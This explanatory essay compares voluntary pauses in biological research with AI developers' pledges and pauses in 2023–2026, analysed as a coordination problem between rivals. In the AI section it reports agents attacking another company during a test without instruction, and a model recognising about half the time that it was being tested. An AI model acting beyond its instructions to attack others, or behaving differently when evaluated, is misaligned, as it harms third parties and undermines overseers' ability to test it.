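H5N1 is a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets. The American government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* on 20 December to publish the teams' main conclusions without the details, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

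A month later, in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012), Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. They would stop making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012) adds that they would also halt experiments with the existing ferret strains. In the letter, which Lab Manager quotes, they accepted that they had to explain the work's benefits and their safety measures, and offered the pause as time for discussion.

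The two teams had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and they published the details in June 2012, while the pause was still in force, as Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reports. The pause therefore delayed follow-up work but did not threaten their credit for being first. Many of the other leading laboratories had also signed, so the two teams had less reason to fear being overtaken.

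The voluntary moratorium on H5N1 transmission research was meant to last sixty days but lasted a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that the work was essential for pandemic preparedness and that some countries had reviewed its safety. They report that Dutch advisers still considered Rotterdam's enhanced level-3 laboratory adequate, while Canada's public health agency wanted level 4, the strictest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. In January 2013, the researchers declared the moratorium over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, although they acknowledged that some countries had not yet met its aims.

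Kawaoka defended the work by pointing out that the ferret strain had needed only nine mutations, two of which were already circulating in wild viruses. If nature may produce the virus anyway, a pause delays the surveillance that could detect it. Critics doubted that the benefit to surveillance justified the danger, and in October 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments of this kind for three years.

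In July 2026 the U.S. government went further with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for experiments that make a biological agent more transmissible, or change it in certain other ways, if the result could do significant harm to society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such work, interprets the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objects that the broad definitions will impede the response to future outbreaks.

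### Genome editing that children inherit

A change to a human embryo's genes passes to the resulting person's descendants. After biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, two groups published warnings in March 2015. Lanphier and colleagues asked for a voluntary moratorium in *Don't edit the human germ line*, and Baltimore, Berg and colleagues discouraged clinical use in *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*. Baltimore and Berg had signed the 1974 appeal. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos.

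Many more people could have broken this pause than the one on bird flu, since the work needed only skill in gene editing and a cooperative fertility clinic. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. *MIT Technology Review* had just found the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had alerted the public. The public therefore learned of the breach only after the twins were born, when nobody could undo it.

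Other researchers' restraint owed a good deal to law. Many European countries had banned heritable genome editing by treaty or statute, and since late 2015 Congress had barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. Chinese ministry guidelines also prohibited it, but China had no specific criminal penalty. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for illegal medical practice, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime from 2021.

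One person's judgement had overridden nearly everybody else's, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Under a grim trigger, other scientists would have punished the breach by going ahead themselves, starting a race. Instead, they condemned the man who had done it. Because this punishment fell only on him, everyone else still had a reason to keep the pause. In 2019, Lander, Baylis and colleagues called in *Nature* for a formal worldwide moratorium. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that year that he wanted to edit embryos too, his country's health ministry called it premature.

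### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody can make one yet, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should. Immune systems recognise molecules by shape, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

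Some of the 38 signatories had hoped to build a mirror bacterium, and most had been sceptical of the danger. The group asked funders to refuse such projects and recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. It also suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks, but wanted no new limits on mirror molecules for use as drugs.

Scientists give up little by pausing, because other methods can make whatever a mirror bacterium might manufacture, as Adamala and colleagues point out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. A scientist who accepts the analysis has no reason to build a mirror bacterium whatever rivals do, so the pause doesn't depend on rivals trusting each other. The danger comes from people who reject the analysis,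 think they could control the organism or want a weapon. The RAND report summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* warns about all three.

After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against mirror life. By 2026, signatories writing for Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still aimed to create it. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* also found no active project, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded some, a few as recently as 2019. This evidence covers what scientists say they are doing, so it might not reveal a secret project.

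Institutions have started to turn the call into rules. A footnote in the July 2026 American policy lists mirror organisms among the work that federal money may not support. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. No binding global ban exists, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes, and much privately funded work remains outside the restrictions.

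Some scientists think the risk is overstated. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells because the drugs' action doesn't depend on handedness. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Experiments on individual molecules can narrow this disagreement, but observing how a whole mirror bacterium behaves would require making one.

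Zhu (2025), whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror molecules, agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms but considers limits on basic research premature. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and it has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machinery that cells use to build proteins. He proposes waiting to write the rules until someone assembles the first ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts.

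The RAND researchers doubt that there will be a reliable warning, and it is already unclear whether the first possible case counts. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. The Straits Times does not consider it alive. People could dispute whether the cell reaches Zhu's checkpoint, so a checkpoint can restrain them only if they agree beforehand on what counts as reaching it.

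Scientists on both sides of this dispute would set limits that spare their own work. Zhu would not restrict work on mirror ribosomes. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning, wants the line drawn well short of a living cell, but he co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, which the warning exempts. This recalls the complaint about Asilomar that people with an interest in the research were setting its limits, though that interest does not make either man wrong.

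### Who held the money

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could have gone ahead** | Laboratories that had the new methods | A few well-equipped flu laboratories | Gene editors with access to a fertility clinic | Nobody yet, but some could have worked towards it |
| **What they gained by waiting** | Safety rules and public trust | Time to win approval | Safer methods and public consent | Avoiding a shared disaster at little cost |
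| **How a breach would come to light** | Publication | Publication or an accident | A trial register or a birth | Publication, and perhaps purchases |
| **Who controlled money and publication** | Mainly the NIH; journals | Governments; two journals under official pressure | Funders, regulators and journals, but one scientist got round them | Public funders and journals; private money is freer |
| **How long restraint lasted** | Seven months, then rules | One year | Just under three years | Since December 2024 |
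| **What ended it** | Agreement at Asilomar | Reviews in some countries | One scientist's breach | Still in force |

The first seven months of the recombinant DNA pause are the best evidence of voluntary restraint. The work was feasible, scientists wanted to do it, and no rule stopped them. Even then, most of them depended on the NIH and might reasonably have expected it to side with Berg. The mirror-bacteria call was also voluntary at first, but scientists have not had much temptation to ignore it.

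The H5N1 researchers chose to stop, but only after their government had intervened over publication. Law mattered most in the case of heritable genome editing. Voluntary statements set the standard, but many people held back because a regulator would not allow the work or a court could punish it.

None of the four pauses began with inspections. The American policy of 2026 comes closer to inspection, because scientists who apply for federal money must declare in writing whether their work falls under the ban. A review board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year, and a scientist who fails to report dangerous work can lose up to five years of federal funding. Institutions that take federal money must also report such work when it is funded by others. Laboratories that rely entirely on private money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures and warned that not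 doing so may affect later applications.

### The pauses nobody remembers

These cases are a small and biased sample. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and counted only one earlier case in the United States. Time's *Doomsday* found one precedent for the 1974 appeal, a 1939 request by a handful of physicists that their colleagues stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

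That precedent failed at first. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined to join and published its measurements of the neutrons released by fission that spring. The others then resumed publishing. Secrecy took hold in the United States only in 1940, when journal editors agreed to hold papers back.

Successful restraint also goes unrecorded when it is private. Berg's decision to postpone his own experiment is well known only because of the public appeal that followed. Other scientists have presumably dropped dangerous projects without telling anyone. Restraint therefore looks rarer than it is, while appeals for a pause look more effective than they are because failed appeals are missing too. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the four cases cannot show how often a pause succeeds.

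## What AI developers did between 2023 and 2026

The biologists who paused gave up little by waiting, and most of them depended on public money. AI developers depend on customers and investors, who can move to whichever company is ahead. Their record since 2023 shows whether self-interest can slow a race when developers who wait risk losing both.

### The pause that nobody started

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which Elon Musk and other signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the developers would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a pause.

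No leading developer paused. The large companies spent tens of billions of dollars to avoid falling behind, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, and by late 2024 Musk's own company, xAI, was raising $6 billion to buy 100,000 chips. Racing can be consistent with wanting a collective pause, since a developer in a stag hunt also races if it expects the others to.

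The developers may also have seen little to gain from waiting. In La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains that in 2023 he was not convinced that slowing down made much sense, because the models were still too limited for serious study of deception, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states wait because they expect to learn something. By that reasoning, a developer that expected to learn little had no reason to stop.

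### Promises that depend on rivals

By January 2026, some developers were saying they would rather slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke at Davos in favour of a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Such statements require no sacrifice and give a rival little to act on, and neither man offered to slow down first. If each developer will slow down only after the others have, none of them will, even if all are sincere.

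Some developers have made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI revised its policy in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. She reads the clause as permission to cut corners once somebody else does. The clause also resembles the threats that support cooperation in repeated games, and it could deter a rival that would rather have both developers be cautious than have both rush.

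The clause is a weak deterrent when there are many developers, because one careless developer is enough to trigger it. If each of four rivals had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing such a system, there would be a 34 percent chance that OpenAI had grounds to relax its requirements. If it did, even the rivals that had not released one would face a less careful OpenAI.

In a February 2026 policy revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, whatever its rivals did, if its safeguards were inadequate. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, says Anthropic later offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep. A developer in a stag hunt would make the same change if it lost confidence in its rivals, but so would a developer that had never wanted to pause and needed a better excuse.

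### Pauses after an incident

The first large pauses of 2026 followed a security incident and had little to do with what rivals were doing. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test without being told to. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold, and its headline describes Meta as speeding up.

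OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training that summer. Amodei has acknowledged similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

A company whose software has just attacked another company has good reason to pause, regardless of what its rivals do. It may face lawsuits, lose customers or cause something worse next time. The company bears most of these risks itself, so it would want to reduce them even if it had no competitors. The pauses show that developers respond to danger once it is visible, but they are poor evidence of reciprocity. Two companies paused in the same season, but each had its own incidents to deal with.

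They do give some idea of how much a short pause harms a developer's competitive position. OpenAI later wrote of a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). By 19 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that the model matched Anthropic's newest, Claude Fable 5.2, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It was three points behind on a similar index by the company Artificial Analysis.

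OpenAI therefore stayed at or near the frontier, although it might have been ahead without the pauses. Test scores may also not capture everything OpenAI lost by pausing. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and that he still mostly uses an Anthropic model.

A pause also doesn't guarantee that a developer will wait until outsiders are satisfied. Rodriguez reports that safety testers could not tell whether an earlier version of Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI, which released the model anyway.

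### A proposal and a matching pledge

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents might do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

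He proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. As Infobae points out, this lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow it down, and every step that would slow it depended on somebody else.

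The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. More than 1,300 computer scientists, including employees of AI companies, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, as Fudenberg and Koh note. Later that month, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House on their internal controls, but it was voluntary and did not set a pace for development.

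Altman's pledge is the clearest case of reciprocity in the record. Anthropic moved first without waiting for a promise in return, and OpenAI, its main rival, followed. Theory predicts this in a stag hunt when one developer's move is visible. The move was also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI have given less access than they promised because they have trade secrets to protect.

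On 5 November, METR, an outside observer, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A rival would want to know this. Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was still gathering its evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. He also admitted that the company had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder to check. He wanted to protect trade secrets and to avoid showing others how to go faster. Details that would let a rival verify how fast a developer is moving may also help the rival move faster.

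### A six-week delay

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei did not attribute the delay to any incident and would extend it if necessary.

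Anthropic's decision to wait is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses, because it did not depend on what rivals did and no new emergency forced it. But Anthropic also had a selfish reason to wait, since anyone who stole the weights could help a competitor catch up.

How much a developer gives up by pausing depends on how close its rivals are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months.

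UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects at Anthropic continued during the pause and would make up some of the lost time. But Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. A company that worked twice as fast as a year earlier but stopped completely for six weeks would still do about 1.8 times as much work as in the previous year.

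Rivals have little means of checking the delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Rivals do have some evidence from the company's prospectus, which had told investors in October, before the shares went on sale, that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even this sceptical writer believes that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus is a costly signal, but it does not show how fast the rest of the company is working or when the delay will end.

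Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more powerful model. If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15 percent of the time between models, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up between two thirds and nearly all of it. Both rules would exempt safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies under its voluntary rule.

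Anthropic's largest recent sacrifice may have been a delayed release. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, delaying a release doesn't slow a developer's internal progress, but it hides that progress from rivals for longer. Holding back a finished product can protect the public from it but also make a joint slowdown harder to arrange.

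### Who answered whom

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety improved. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed common limits of this kind eight days earlier.

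The table compares the main acts of 2026.

| Act | Dependence on rivals | What rivals could verify | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos statements | Conditional on every rival, and nobody slowed down | Nothing | None |
| OpenAI's pauses | Unilateral, after incidents | Mainly OpenAI's own account | "Real", but OpenAI stayed near the frontier |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic went first and OpenAI matched it | Published findings, with redactions | Some exposure of secrets |
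| OpenAI's perplexity figures | Unilateral, and Amodei welcomed them | Little, because the figures come from OpenAI's internal code | Rivals learn where it stands |
| Anthropic's delay | Unilateral, and OpenAI followed with a proposal, not a delay | Company statements, including the prospectus | At least six weeks of pretraining |

Developers have responded to one another's disclosures with disclosures of their own, but they have not slowed down when a rival did. One explanation is that they are building cooperation in a sensible order, since a developer has to know how fast a rival is moving before it can respond. OpenAI has complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which supports this explanation. The other explanation is that developers give up less by disclosing information than by slowing down. If evaluators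 confirmed that one company had slowed down and its rivals still didn't respond, that would favour the second explanation.

The speed of AI development may also be unusually hard to observe. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, compares the problem with arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not ban underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, and the SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. Amodei cites SALT as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering customers' questions.

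### Competition law and self-interest

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, which hinders a private deal to slow down together even among developers that trust one another. A company can still pause alone or admit evaluators. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and his September plan would need the government to exempt the companies from the antitrust rules.

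Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a joint slowdown. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, two companies could enrich themselves at their customers' expense by agreeing to do less research. A regulator would have to decide whether the slowdown protected people from a danger or shielded the companies from competition.

The two companies now differ on how to get around this problem. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on standards, while Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Under Amodei's proposal, a public agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or release models beyond them without suitable safeguards. Because the government would impose this limit on everybody, it would not be an agreement between rivals, and it would also bind developers that refused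 to join a voluntary agreement.

OpenAI's plan does not name a verifier or a penalty for breaking the limits. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) makes the same criticism of Pachocki's original proposal, which also did not specify what safety milestone would allow developers to go further. If the agreed standards limited speed, they could need the same legal exemption as Amodei's September plan. In early December, both companies' plans were still proposals.

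Many critics think the leading companies would profit from a slowdown. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS (*Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*) that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. The developers spend billions on training, so they could earn more by selling their existing models, and the higher earnings would appeal to investors before a share offering. She expects a slowdown to lead to regulation that would hurt their cheaper competitors, namely Chinese developers and those that let anyone download their models.

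Other critics are more concerned with who writes the rules. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it. UA.News reported that a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge. He says that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate over AI is public and people are wary of the industry.

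A developer that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, but all of them may gain if they slow down together, as in any cartel. The companies can therefore be right that slowing down is costly even if a joint slowdown would be profitable. The profit motive can explain why they ask for a common rule, whether or not the danger is real. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model describes a different market, in which joint progress raises everybody's profits and a slowdown is worthwhile only because of the risk. If Mikhailov is right that customers barely use the newest models, the real market is less like the one in the pacing model, and the charge of regulatory capture is stronger.

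Anthropic's conduct does not fully fit either explanation. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to delay its own training before any rule applied to its rivals. But the delay began shortly before the largest share offering in history, and the company kept releasing new products. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the second essay came out, but this is weak evidence either way because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

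Some people reject a slowdown without suspecting anyone's motives. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, expects developers to advance only as fast as the market can absorb their products, and considers much of the alarm about self-improving AI exaggerated. Minyang Jiang, an executive at the lending company Credibly, objects that a developer that holds back loses ground to those that continue. These arguments imply that a slowdown would be unnecessary or futile, but neither would apply if the danger were large and all the leading developers faced the same limit.

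### China and the United States

Jiang's objection is hardest to answer when the developer that keeps going is in another country. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fear of AI a hoax. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

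Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft and copying. The New Indian Express objects that this is a misreading of the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a weaker state may race while the leader pauses. The weaker state stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and a shortage of chips doesn't increase that fear.

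The model's formulas only partly support this objection. In the earlier example, with a capability gap of 0.2, the weaker state races unless it considers a catastrophe at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Doubling the gap raises that figure to 4.1, so a larger American lead makes China slightly more willing to race alone. But the larger lead also cuts China's chance of winning such a race from 38 to 8 percent. Chip controls could therefore limit the damage when a rival refuses to pause, but they would not give the rival any reason to join the pause.

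American companies' lead over Chinese companies also limits how long they can wait. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but he estimates that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Unless China also slows down, they could gain that much time only by first widening the lead or by giving it up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead.

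In his November essay, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused too. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If so, the companies need a way to trust one another and China. If not, the preference he expressed at Davos for a pause that everyone joined had limits he did not mention there, and better monitoring would not bring about a long pause.

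Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. In a stag hunt, a visible first move like this can start a joint pause, and the option to resume limits the loss if China doesn't follow. The loss would still be considerable, because waiting three months for an answer would use up between a quarter and half of the lead that Amodei describes.
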